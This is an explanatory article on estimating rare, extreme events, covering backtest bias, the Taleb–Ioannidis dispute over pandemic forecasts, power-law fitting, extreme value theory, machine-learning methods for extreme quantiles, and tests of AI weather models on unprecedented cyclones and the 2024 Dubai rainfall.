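A backtest, which applies a model to past data and averages the errors it would have made, has the same problem. Squaring the errors may make it worse, because squaring a variable halves its tail exponent: P(X² > y) = P(X > √y) = y^(−α/2). Suppose a model's errors have α = 2.2. Their variance is finite, but their squares have α = 1.1, so a backtest over 1,000 independent days will typically give little more than half of the true mean squared error. Holding back a test set doesn't help, because an event missing from the whole record is also missing from the test set.

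Choosing between models by backtest adds another error, because it favours models that never warn of a rare event, which look best until one comes. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) mention in *The Probability Conflation* that the hedge funds with the best track records were the most vulnerable in 2008.

### The probability of an event and its expected loss

The probability that a loss exceeds some level K is much easier to estimate, because it only requires counting. If 20 of 1,000 independent past losses exceeded K, the estimate is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The amount by which losses exceed K does not affect either figure, so both would be the same if the 20 losses had been a thousand times larger.

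For the same reason, the probability alone is a poor measure of the danger. Taleb, Richman and colleagues split the contribution that losses above K make to the expected loss into two terms:

G(K) = K · P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term is the probability multiplied by the loss at the threshold. The second accounts for how far losses exceed the threshold. For a Pareto tail, the second term is 1/(α − 1) times the first, so it is half as large at α = 3 and ten times as large at α = 1.1.

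Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance per year of causing a loss above $100 million, but the first has α = 3 and the second has α = 1.1. Losses above the threshold add $1.5 million a year to the expected loss from the first hazard and $11 million to that from the second. If α were 1 or below, the amount would be infinite. Even an exactly correct forecast of the 1% probability therefore doesn't show an insurer which hazard should cost more to cover.

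Probability and expected loss can also move in opposite directions. If a hazard changes from a 10% chance of losing 10 to a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a loss becomes less likely but the expected loss rises from 1 to 10. CAIA, an association for investment analysts, retells an example of Taleb's in which a trader thinks the market will probably rise but has bet against it. The bet makes sense if, for example, the market has an 80% chance of rising 1% and a 20% chance of falling 10%, because the expected change is then −1.2%.

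Taleb, Richman and colleagues also examine errors in the probability itself. For a power-law tail, the level that losses exceed with probability p is L·p^(−1/α), where L is a constant. If a forecaster states a probability ten times too high, the calculated level is too low by a factor of about 2 at α = 3, 8 at α = 1.1 and 100 at α = 0.5. They then treat p as uncertain and give it a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has parameters a and b. The expected level is finite only if α exceeds 1/a, so a bounded error in the probability can correspond to an unbounded error in the size of the event. This depends on how ignorant the forecaster is. With a = 1 and b = 1, every probability is equally plausible and the expected level is infinite for α ≤ 1. With a = 5, which gives much less weight to probabilities near zero, it is finite for any α above 0.2.

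The paper is a reply to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who study tournaments in which people give probabilities for yes-or-no questions and hold that these probabilities can be informative about tail risk. Taleb, Richman and colleagues answer that skill at predicting P(X > K) provides no information on the expected loss. This is too strong, because for a Pareto tail with a known exponent α, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss beyond K, so a good probability is useful to anyone who also has an estimate of α. If losses cannot exceed some maximum M, losses above K must contribute between K times and M times P(X > K) to the expected loss. Anyone who recommends precautions against a rare disaster also relies on some judgement that it isn't too improbable. Their argument does show that a tournament score is no substitute for knowledge of the tail.

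### The dispute over pandemic forecasts

In June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two groups argued over what all this means for a real decision.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, had analysed the deaths from epidemics over the past 2,500 years and found them extremely fat-tailed. The data covered 72 epidemics, and the estimated α was below 1, which would make the expected number of deaths infinite if nothing limited it. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo offer a mechanism as well. Infections multiply, so the number of deaths is roughly e^r, where r is the growth rate added up over time. If r has an exponential distribution with rate λ, then

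P(e^r > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ·ln x) = x^(−λ)

which is a power law with α = λ. In their example λ is 0.5. A thin-tailed uncertainty about growth has become a fat-tailed uncertainty about deaths, with an infinite mean.

They conclude that a forecast of a single number is nearly worthless here, even if it comes true, because it leaves out the outcomes that matter most. Decisions should depend on the tail. The Dutch build their dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record, and a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane without waiting for better data. In a pandemic, early measures such as quarantines for travellers and face masks are a small burden compared with the harm they may prevent, and delay lets infections multiply. They regard lockdowns as a result of having neglected those earlier measures. They also object to judging forecasts by what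 happened afterwards, because people react to a warning and so prevent what it predicted.

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) describe a more ordinary kind of failure in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. Planners in New York expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care units. On 10 April, when the number of intensive care beds in use fell for the first time, 18,569 patients were in hospital and 4,908 were in intensive care. A Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. The causes Ioannidis and colleagues list include poor data, the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and calculations in which a small error grows exponentially. They expect better data and more realistic models to fix some of these problems. They also point out that some models were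 wrong even about the next day's deaths, so changed behaviour can't explain all the failures.

Ioannidis and colleagues also call the attack on single-number forecasts a straw man, because serious modellers already predict a whole distribution. They accept drastic precautions while little is known about a new disease, but want them reassessed as evidence comes in. They argue that precautions can also have extreme consequences, such as disrupted treatment of tuberculosis. The June version of their paper cites an estimate of 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths by 2025 under prolonged lockdown. Fire insurance is not worth buying if it costs more than the house. And nobody can follow the advice to "prepare for the worst" without first deciding whether the worst is an event with a probability of 0.1% or one in a hundred trillion.

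About 450,000 people had died of COVID-19 when they wrote that version. The confirmed toll later passed seven million, so their contrast with the 50 million deaths of the 1918 influenza was premature, but the hospital forecasts were still wrong.

The sharpest disagreement is over the 72 epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues say the sample has "astounding selection bias", because the worst outbreaks are more likely to be recorded. Thousands of others may have killed over 1,000 people each without leaving a record, and the first epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa in the data is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo reply that extreme value theory deliberately studies the largest events, and that their data probably include most epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. Their estimates of α also stayed similar across nine random selections of 30 epidemics.

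The reply works for small outbreaks because, under a power law, the distribution of sizes above 1,000 deaths does not depend on how many outbreaks stayed below that level. It is weaker for epidemics above the threshold that are missing from the record. If chroniclers recorded large epidemics more reliably than moderate ones, every random sample of their records has the same bias. For example, if the true α is 1 and the chance of being recorded rises with the square root of an epidemic's size, the recorded epidemics will have an α of 0.5. This bias disappears above the size at which the record becomes complete, so an estimate based on only the very largest epidemics would be safer.

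The two sides are also partly arguing about different probabilities. One is how often per century an epidemic kills more than a million people. This is the right figure for deciding how much to invest in preparation, and it doesn't depend on how many small epidemics went unrecorded. The other is the chance that a newly detected outbreak will become that deadly, which depends heavily on the unrecorded ones. If, for illustration, 10 of the 72 recorded epidemics killed more than a million people, the record would suggest a 14% chance for a new outbreak. If 10,000 smaller epidemics are missing from the record, the chance is 0.1%. Taleb and colleagues have the better case on preparation, and Ioannidis and colleagues on how to read the first reports of an unfamiliar disease. Neither figure is enough to decide what to do once a virus has spread across several continents, because few outbreaks, recorded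 or unrecorded, spread that far.

In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Taleb about single-number forecasts but warned that forecasting whole distributions is very hard. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo reply that it is even harder than that, because a distribution built from past observations ends at the largest of them. They rely on the tail exponent, which can be estimated much more accurately than the mean, to extrapolate beyond the data, as extreme value theory does with the generalized Pareto distribution. This works only if the tail has the assumed shape.

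### Testing for a power law

On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the exceedance probabilities of a power law form a straight line with slope −α. Many claims of power laws are based on little more than a plot that looks straight. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that fitting a line to such a plot can give grossly wrong exponents. Neighbouring points are not independent, and the few largest events strongly influence the slope. Other distributions can also look straight over a limited range. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo used this kind of fit for their nine selections of epidemics. They call it naive but say that its results agree with more rigorous estimates.

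Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, propose a stricter procedure. It starts with a maximum-likelihood estimate, the exponent under which the observed values would have been most probable. For n values above a threshold m, this is

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m)

The standard error of the estimated exponent α̂ is about α̂/√n, so with 72 values it is about 12% of the estimate. This makes the exponent easier to estimate than the mean, as long as the power law holds.

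A goodness-of-fit test then checks whether the data follow a power law. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. The researcher draws many artificial samples from the fitted power law, measures the same gap in each, and rejects the power law if the gap in the real data is larger than in nearly all of them. Finally, a likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under the power law and under alternatives such as the log-normal distribution. When Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to quantities that others had described as power laws, some were consistent with the claim and others were not. They add that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range.

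Passing the test is weak evidence when the sample is small, since several distributions may fit a few dozen extreme events equally well. Those distributions can give very different probabilities for events ten times larger than any on record.

Ioannidis and colleagues raise this objection about the pandemic data, doubting that the Pareto distribution fits measurably better than a gamma distribution fitted to the logarithms of the death counts. Under this alternative, the death counts would still have a fat tail. A gamma distribution falls off essentially exponentially, and by the calculation above for e^r, an exponential tail in the logarithm becomes a power-law tail in the number of deaths, apart from a slowly changing factor.

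A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, but in practice this may not make past data much more reliable. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo give an example in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. Values beyond the once-in-1,000 level contribute about 14% of the mean, which is more than for a Pareto variable with α = 1.5. Beyond the once-in-a-million level, they contribute 0.3%, against 1% for the Pareto. So a short record can badly understate the mean even if the test correctly rejects a power law.

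### Physical upper limits

No real loss is infinite. An epidemic can't kill more people than there are, and an earthquake can't release more energy than the rocks have stored. *Assessing Catastrophes* (Ricci and Sheng, 2017) describes a power law for Californian earthquakes that fits very well over a middle range of sizes and increasingly badly above it. On logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line with a slope of −2/3. If it describes the number of earthquakes at or above each size, α is 2/3, and the average earthquake would be infinitely large unless the line bent down somewhere. Ricci and Sheng also discuss "dragon-kings", extreme events that occur much more often than the power law for smaller ones implies. Extending the line can therefore understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

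An upper limit on deaths makes the mean finite for any α, so expected deaths are not literally infinite. To account for the limit, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the bounded scale into an unbounded one, fit a tail to the result, which they call a dual distribution, and then convert the results back. Whether the limit helps a forecaster depends on how far it lies from the data. Suppose epidemic deaths start at 1,000, follow a power law with α = 0.8 and are capped at 8 billion. The mean is then about 116,000 deaths. But a record of 72 epidemics would include, on average, only one with more than about 210,000 deaths, and epidemics above that level account for 93% of the mean. The sample average would therefore be almost as uninformative as it would be without a limit.

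A limit close to the recorded losses is far more useful. In the example with α = 1.1 and 1,000 observations, 53% of the mean came from losses above the once-in-1,000 level of 534. If a contract caps every loss at 1,000, that share falls to 14%, and the true mean falls from 11 to 6. The cap also makes the exact shape of the tail above 1,000 irrelevant to the contract holder, although someone else may have to bear the rest of the loss.

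## Theory: estimating unseen extremes with extreme value theory

Few types of loss are capped near the largest loss on record, so forecasters usually have to assume something about the tail beyond the data. Extreme value theory offers an assumption that holds approximately for most familiar distributions, regardless of their shape in the middle.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

Take a high threshold u and keep only the observations above it. The amount by which an observation exceeds u is its excess. As u rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution:

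P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape parameter γ sets how fast large excesses become rare. If γ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/γ. If γ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the limit for both the normal and the log-normal distribution. If γ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|γ|. Engelke and colleagues compare the result to the central limit theorem, which similarly gives averages a common shape, and note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet the result's conditions. The exceptions include tails even fatter than a power law, such as P(X > x) = 1/ln x.

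The reason for this particular formula is that a limiting shape has to survive a further rise in the threshold. Let H(y) be the limiting probability that an excess is larger than y, in suitable units. Raising the threshold by s can then only stretch the shape, because otherwise it would not have settled. So for some stretch factor a that depends on s,

H(s + a·y) = H(s) · H(y)

The function (1 + γy)^(−1/γ) satisfies this with a = 1 + γs, since 1 + γ(s + (1 + γs)y) = (1 + γs)(1 + γy). No other continuous tail does, apart from a change of units. A Pareto variable has this property at every threshold. Its excesses over u satisfy P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + y/u)^(−α), which is the formula above with γ = 1/α and σ = u/α. Most other distributions only approach this form.

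### Extrapolating a quantile

Suppose the threshold u is the quantile at level τ₀, so that a fraction 1 − τ₀ of observations lie above it. Solving the formula for the quantile at a higher level τ gives

Q(τ) ≈ u + (σ/γ) · {[(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)]^γ − 1}

or u + σ · ln[(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)] if γ = 0. Hydrologists, insurers and, more recently, researchers who forecast rare outputs of language models extrapolate in this way.

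For example, let the threshold be 10, at the 95th percentile, and let the scale be 2. The 99.99th percentile is 500 times rarer than the threshold, because 0.05/0.0001 = 500. The estimates for three values of γ are:

| γ | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 17.8 | 22.4 |
| 0.3 | 14.1 | 24.9 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | 14.9 | 34.3 | 95.4 |

The three estimates differ by less than 2 at the 99th percentile, where a record of 1,000 observations contains about ten larger values, but at the 99.99th percentile the largest estimate is more than four times the smallest.

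A modest sample may not be enough to distinguish these values of γ. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of γ is about (1 + γ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. A record of 1,000 observations has about 50 exceedances over the 95th percentile, so if the true γ is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.18. Estimates of 0 and 0.5 would both be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 680 exceedances, or about 13,500 observations.

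Gupta and Deo (2026) simulate the effect on estimates of risk in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*. They generated fat-tailed losses in ten variables and estimated the tail from 1,000 observations with 100 exceedances. They repeated this 1,000 times to estimate the losses of a portfolio of the ten variables. The true 95th percentile of the portfolio's loss was 2.48, and 95% of the estimates lay between 2.33 and 2.82. The true 99.9th percentile was 11.9, and the estimates ranged from 9.1 to 18.1. The true average loss beyond that level was 18.7, and the estimates ranged from 12.8 to 37.3. These ranges are too narrow, because Gupta and Deo trained the method's neural network only once.

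### Choosing the threshold

The generalized Pareto formula may not describe the exceedances well if the threshold is low. Raising the threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer exceedances to fit it to, which increases random error.

The formula can become accurate very slowly, as it does for the log-normal distribution, whose γ is 0 in the limit. For a variable whose logarithm is standard normal, the generalized Pareto tail that fits best just above the 95th percentile has γ ≈ 0.28. Extending that tail gives 48 for the 99.99th percentile (the true value is 41) and 185 for the 99.9999th (the true value is 116). Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile only lowers the best-fitting γ to 0.21. Analysts often check whether the estimate of γ stays stable as the threshold rises, but a drift from 0.28 to 0.21 is far too small to notice in 1,000 observations.

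A higher threshold can also increase the error. In a preliminary test with 20 variables, Gupta and Deo estimated a portfolio's average loss beyond its 95th percentile. The error was 7% when the threshold was the 80th percentile of the size of the observations, and 23% when it was the 90th. They attribute the difference to the larger number of exceedances at the lower threshold, which made the training of their network more stable.

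### Predicting extreme outcomes

A flood forecaster may want the 99.99th percentile of tomorrow's river level given today's rainfall and soil moisture. The usual method, quantile regression, minimises a loss that weights each unit of underprediction by τ and each unit of overprediction by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9999, the best prediction balances a few outcomes above it against thousands below. In 5,000 days of data, the expected number of days above the true quantile is only 0.5, and hardly any of the days will resemble today.

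Extreme quantile regression first uses an ordinary method to estimate a moderate quantile for each input x, such as the 95th percentile. A second model, fitted to the excesses over that quantile, then estimates a scale σ(x) and a shape γ(x), which are used in the quantile formula to calculate more extreme quantiles. Engelke and colleagues describe versions that estimate σ(x) and γ(x) with decision trees, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. In a random forest version, the forest determines how similar each past day is to today, and the excesses of more similar days get more weight in the fit. This division is sensible because machine learning only has to interpolate between familiar inputs, but it does not help when the input itself is unfamiliar, such as a day with unprecedented rainfall.

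The same idea extends conformal prediction, which sets the width of a prediction interval from a model's errors on held-back calibration cases. With 999 calibration cases, the standard method can't guarantee coverage above 99.9%, because that would require estimating errors larger than any observed. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) instead fit a generalized Pareto tail to the errors. Under assumptions about the tail, coverage approaches the intended level as the sample grows.

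### Learning from the direction of extreme inputs

Extreme inputs need a different method, partly because ordinary training gives them almost no weight. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin, 2026) splits the expected loss into the average loss on ordinary inputs and the average loss on extreme ones, each multiplied by its probability. If one input in 1,000 is extreme and the two averages are equal, doubling the loss on extreme inputs raises the total by only 0.1%. A model with that doubled loss would still have a lower total if its average loss on ordinary inputs fell by just over 0.1%, so training would favor it.

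The remedy assumes multivariate regular variation, which extends the power law to several variables. An input vector X has a size ‖X‖ and a direction X/‖X‖, which records the proportions between the variables. Under regular variation, size and direction are almost independent once the size is large enough. If the relationship between the inputs and the outcome also stabilizes as the inputs grow, the best prediction for very large inputs depends only on their direction. So the researcher trains a model on only the directions of the k largest inputs.

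Suppose two tributaries meet above a town, and we want to predict which of its two dykes will come under more strain in an unprecedented flood. Flows of 3,000 and 1,000 cubic metres per second are far larger than any in the data, but they have the same direction as flows of 300 and 100, which the data does cover. If the left dyke came under more strain in moderate floods with this three-to-one ratio, the method predicts that it will in the larger flood too.

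This works for outcomes that don't keep growing with the inputs, such as a class or a proportion, but flood damage does keep growing. Earlier work on regression required a bounded outcome. Researchers could transform the outcome to meet this requirement, but Leroux and colleagues point out that the guarantees then hold only for the transformed outcome. Converting the average of a transformed variable back doesn't give the average of the original. They therefore predict quantiles, which do convert back under any increasing transformation, and their proofs allow unbounded outcomes. But they still assume that the quantile approaches a function of direction alone. This excludes damage that rises steadily with the flow, unless researchers first rescale it, for example by dividing it by the size of the flow.

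The progression method of Buriticá and Engelke (2024) allows the outcome to grow with the input. It replaces each value of the input and of the outcome with the value at the same percentile of a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. In many cases, the median outcome on this scale for a large input x is close to ax + bx^β with β below 1, which is nearly a straight line. The relative error is controlled only up to a distance beyond the data that depends on the sample size. Beyond the observed range, converting to this scale and back requires an estimate of each variable's tail.

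### Engression and other assumptions

Engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen (2024), needs no assumption about tails. Most regression models assume noise is added to the outcome, Y = f(X) + ε. Engression assumes the noise is added to the input, Y = f(X + ε), and estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each input, not just the average.

For example, suppose f(x) = x², the training inputs run from 1 to 3, and the noise ε, which is added to the input, is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x = 3 the outcomes then range from 2² = 4 to 4² = 16, so they trace the curve as far as x = 4, although no training input was above 3. If the noise were added to the outcome instead, the outcomes at x = 3 would range only from 8 to 10 and contain no information about the curve beyond 3. According to Engelke and colleagues, Shen and Meinshausen prove that f can be recovered outside the range of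 a single input variable under their assumption. The noise determines how far beyond the data this works, which is one unit in the example, and the gain disappears if the noise is actually added to the outcome.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume instead that some derivative of the average outcome stays within the bounds it had inside the data, which gives an upper and a lower limit for the prediction. These limits depend heavily on which derivative is bounded. For example, the slope of x² on [−3, 3] lies between −6 and 6, so bounding the slope puts the value at x = 10 between −33 and 51, which excludes the true value of 100. The second derivative is always 2, and bounding that gives exactly 100. The data can't determine which of the two bounds holds beyond 3.

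### Generative models of tail events

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. Banks and weather forecasters would like to use such models to simulate crashes and storms worse than any on record, for stress tests or as training data for other models. Most generative models feed random noise, usually normally distributed, through a neural network G.

*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) explains why passing Gaussian noise through a standard network cannot produce a power law. Standard networks are Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance, for some fixed L. To produce an output of size x, the noise must therefore be at least about x/L in size. With L = 100, an output beyond 600 requires noise beyond six standard deviations, which occurs about once in 500 million draws,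 whereas a Pareto variable with α = 2 exceeds 600 once in 360,000 draws. A larger L only moves the problem to larger outputs. Training also does little to correct the tail because, as Engelke and colleagues note, the training loss depends mostly on typical cases.

An obvious remedy is to start from fat-tailed noise, and *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* is a recent proposal of this kind.

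The 2026 paper obtains heavy-tailed noise by running the noise process at a randomly varying speed. But *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) found that heavy-tailed noise does not reliably help diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to the training examples. In the paper's error bounds, the heavy-tailed model starts closer to the right distribution, but its training errors add up over all the steps of the reversal. These bounds don't establish which kind of model is more accurate, so the researchers also compared five models on simulated data, rainfall and wildfire sizes.

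Neither fat-tailed model consistently beat the models with normal noise. On the simulated data, one of them produced almost the same tails when Cherkaoui and colleagues set its network's output to zero, so its tails came mostly from the noise, not from what it had learned. Both fat-tailed models did learn useful tails for wildfire sizes, a single variable. The good results with normal noise don't contradict the Lipschitz argument, because most of the comparison covered values within the range of the training data. With 25,000 training examples, a level that one value in 10,000 exceeds still has two or three examples above it for each variable.

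Cherkaoui and colleagues also tested models on a long-tailed set of photographs, in which the rarest class had a tenth as many examples as the most common. The best model with normal noise produced 56% of the expected share of rare classes, while the two models with fat-tailed noise produced 11% and 6%. This is unsurprising because fat-tailed noise is designed for large values rather than rare categories.

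Pachebat transforms the data rather than the noise. The method replaces each value x of a fat-tailed variable with ln(1 + |x|), keeping the sign, then trains an ordinary model and reverses the transformation on its output. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is much easier to learn. In tests with 10 to 100 variables, the typical error in the average of the worst 1% of outcomes was 20–27%, against 42–88% for three specialised alternatives. Pachebat reports no severe divergences, but counts a divergence as severe only if the error, measured as the average gap between matching quantiles, is above 1,000. With a cut-off of 1, the method failed in up to 14% of runs at α = 1.5, the fattest tail in the main benchmark. The alternatives failed in up to 59%, although one of them did better with ten variables.

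The Lipschitz argument also limits the transformed model. The network still turns normal noise into logarithms, so their tails are no fatter than a normal distribution's, and the final tails are no fatter than a log-normal's. The model can approximate a power law over a wide range, but not arbitrarily far into the tail.

Gupta and Deo get an exact power law by using a network to generate only the direction of an extreme event and drawing its size from a Pareto distribution. They tested whether this preserves the link between the losses of two overlapping portfolios when the first portfolio's loss is beyond its 99th percentile. With 1,000 observations, the largest gap between the simulated and true cumulative distributions of the second portfolio's loss was 0.06, compared with 0.15 for a standard fat-tailed distribution fitted to the same number of observations and 0.27 for reusing observed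 extremes. They did not compare their method with other specialised generative models.

### Where the theory stops

All these methods assume that moderately large events follow the same pattern as the largest. Gupta and Deo warn that their method may fail when the mechanism changes with the level. For example, a river may rise more slowly once it overflows into a wide flood plain, or much faster once it breaks a dam. If every recorded flood stayed below the level where the change occurs, the exceedances contain no sign of it, and a stable estimate of γ is falsely reassuring.

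The theory also assumes that the distribution stays the same, which isn't true of a changing climate or market. In the worked example with γ = 0.3, raising the scale from 2 to 2.4 makes values above 46.3 about 1.7 times as frequent. A statistician can let the scale and shape depend on temperature or the year, as in extreme quantile regression. But next decade's temperatures may lie outside the data, and the forecast then also depends on extrapolating how the scale and shape vary with temperature.

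Counting exceedances often overstates the evidence, because a single three-day storm can produce three of them. If 50 exceedances come from 17 storms, the standard error of γ in the earlier example is closer to 0.32 than to 0.18. Held-back data also contain hardly any extremes, so Engelke and colleagues want methods to be judged mainly by mathematical analysis of when they work.

Joint extremes are harder still to estimate, because no simple formula covers every way in which several variables can be extreme together. The main distinction is whether the probability that one variable is extreme, given that another is, falls toward zero as the level rises. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, it does. When one is above its 95th percentile, the other is too about 24% of the time, but at the 99.9th percentile this happens only about 5% of the time. For some other distributions with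 the same correlation, the probability stays substantial at every level. An insurer that covers two coasts could therefore greatly underestimate the chance of paying for both at once by assuming normal dependence, or overestimate it by assuming that the dependence seen in moderate storms persists in extreme ones. Methods based on regular variation become uninformative when the probability falls toward zero, and the alternatives that Engelke and colleagues describe for that case have less statistical theory behind them.

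## Experiments and forecast comparisons: AI models on unprecedented weather

Weather forecasting is a good place to test these theories because observations arrive every day, forecasters can compare results with an independent physics-based method, and researchers can delete particular storms from the training data and retrain a model.

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of motion step by step. An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, which takes the state of the global atmosphere as input, predicts the state a few hours later (often six), and then uses that prediction as the next input. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model.

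AI models now match or beat the best conventional models on average scores, using a fraction of the computation. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that coarse training data help, because the networks learn how small, fast processes affect large-scale weather without reproducing the rapid growth of errors in those processes. But extreme storms hardly affect an average, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models forecast such storms.

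### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this directly with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that is relatively cheap to train. They measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm. From the training data for 1979–2015, they removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This took out a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three classes of hurricane strength. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. (ERA5's coarse grid makes storms look weaker than they are, so these thresholds apply only within that dataset.)

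A model might do badly after such a removal because it has less data. The researchers therefore trained a second version on a dataset of the same size and seasonal mix, from which they had removed random moments but no strong storms. Two more versions lacked the strong storms of only one ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, and a fifth had all the data. They trained each version five times from different random weights, which made 25 models, and started every forecast from 51 slightly different initial states.

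Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h within 24 hours, and its actual pressure was 960 hPa, according to a shorter account of the experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. When the model was trained on the full or randomly thinned data, the pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of the 255 forecasts, though about a day late. When strong storms were removed from the training data, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on the model trained without strong storms would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

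The pattern was the same across the 20 storms. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day, then almost stopped strengthening, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. The predictions stayed near the edge of the training range, which looks more like a saturating network levelling off than a ReLU network continuing in a straight line.

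The problem did not show up in the usual scores. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms, and it predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well.

This version's training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. A tropical cyclone is driven by the heat released when moist air rises and its water vapor condenses, and its winds strengthen markedly as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from a different process and often have weak winds even when their pressure is low.

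Training on strong cyclones from another tropical ocean helped. Each of the two versions that lacked one basin's storms predicted strengthening for every storm tested in that basin, and the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many of them. The version without western Pacific examples did about as well as the one with all the data for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. It did less well on the others, perhaps because it had fewer strong storms to learn from. The western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the cyclones removed in the global version.

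The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that building physical laws into a network would make up for a lack of strong storms in its training data. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the pull of the pressure difference towards the centre roughly balances the forces from the winds' curved path and the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 show this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre. The version trained on all the data violated it about as much as the version trained without strong storms, yet still forecast strong cyclones fairly well.

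The control with randomly thinned data rules out dataset size as the cause, so the experiment is convincing evidence that FourCastNet could not extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5. It doesn't rule out extrapolation over a smaller range, and it covers only one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect the same of newer models because these learn in much the same way, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment on them at this scale, which would be very expensive. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result in a far simpler system, the Lorenz-63 equations for chaotic motion. A network reproduced the motion almost perfectly when trained on examples of all of it, but did very poorly on any part left out of the training data.

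### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, killed five people and cost insurers about $3 billion. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI models had performed on it. In ERA5, rainfall over a 100 by 100 km square around the city averaged 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm. A generalized Pareto tail fitted to the local rainfall gives such an event a return period of about 154 years, but the 90% interval runs from 38 to about 140,000 years, so the local record provides very little information about how rare the event was.

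Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, came close, predicting a peak of more than 50 mm. GraphCast still predicted over 40 mm eight days ahead. The third model, FuXi, got the timing and place right but predicted only about 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the case is evidence that AI models can predict a locally unprecedented event, but not that they do so better than physics-based models.

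The wind and the humidity around Dubai were both high but within the range of the local training data. Only their combination was new, as with the two weather stations with opposite readings, and together they carried more moisture north than on any earlier day. The resulting rainfall, however, exceeded its local training maximum. Sun and colleagues therefore count the event as out-of-distribution, since their definition requires only one input or output variable to exceed its training maximum at that location.

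They distinguish two ways a model could predict such an event. It could learn from weaker storms in the same place, and they use the word "extrapolation" only for this. It could also learn from similar storms of equal or greater strength elsewhere, which they call translocation. They call an event a regional gray swan if the training data contain such storms in other regions, and a global gray swan if the data contain none anywhere. Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan, because the training data include many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

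Training GraphCast from scratch without those storms, as with FourCastNet, would have been the most direct test, but it was too expensive. Sun and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model, continuing its training briefly on altered data. They capped rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. The forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 mm. GraphCast's wind and pressure forecasts remained accurate, and its global scores hardly changed.

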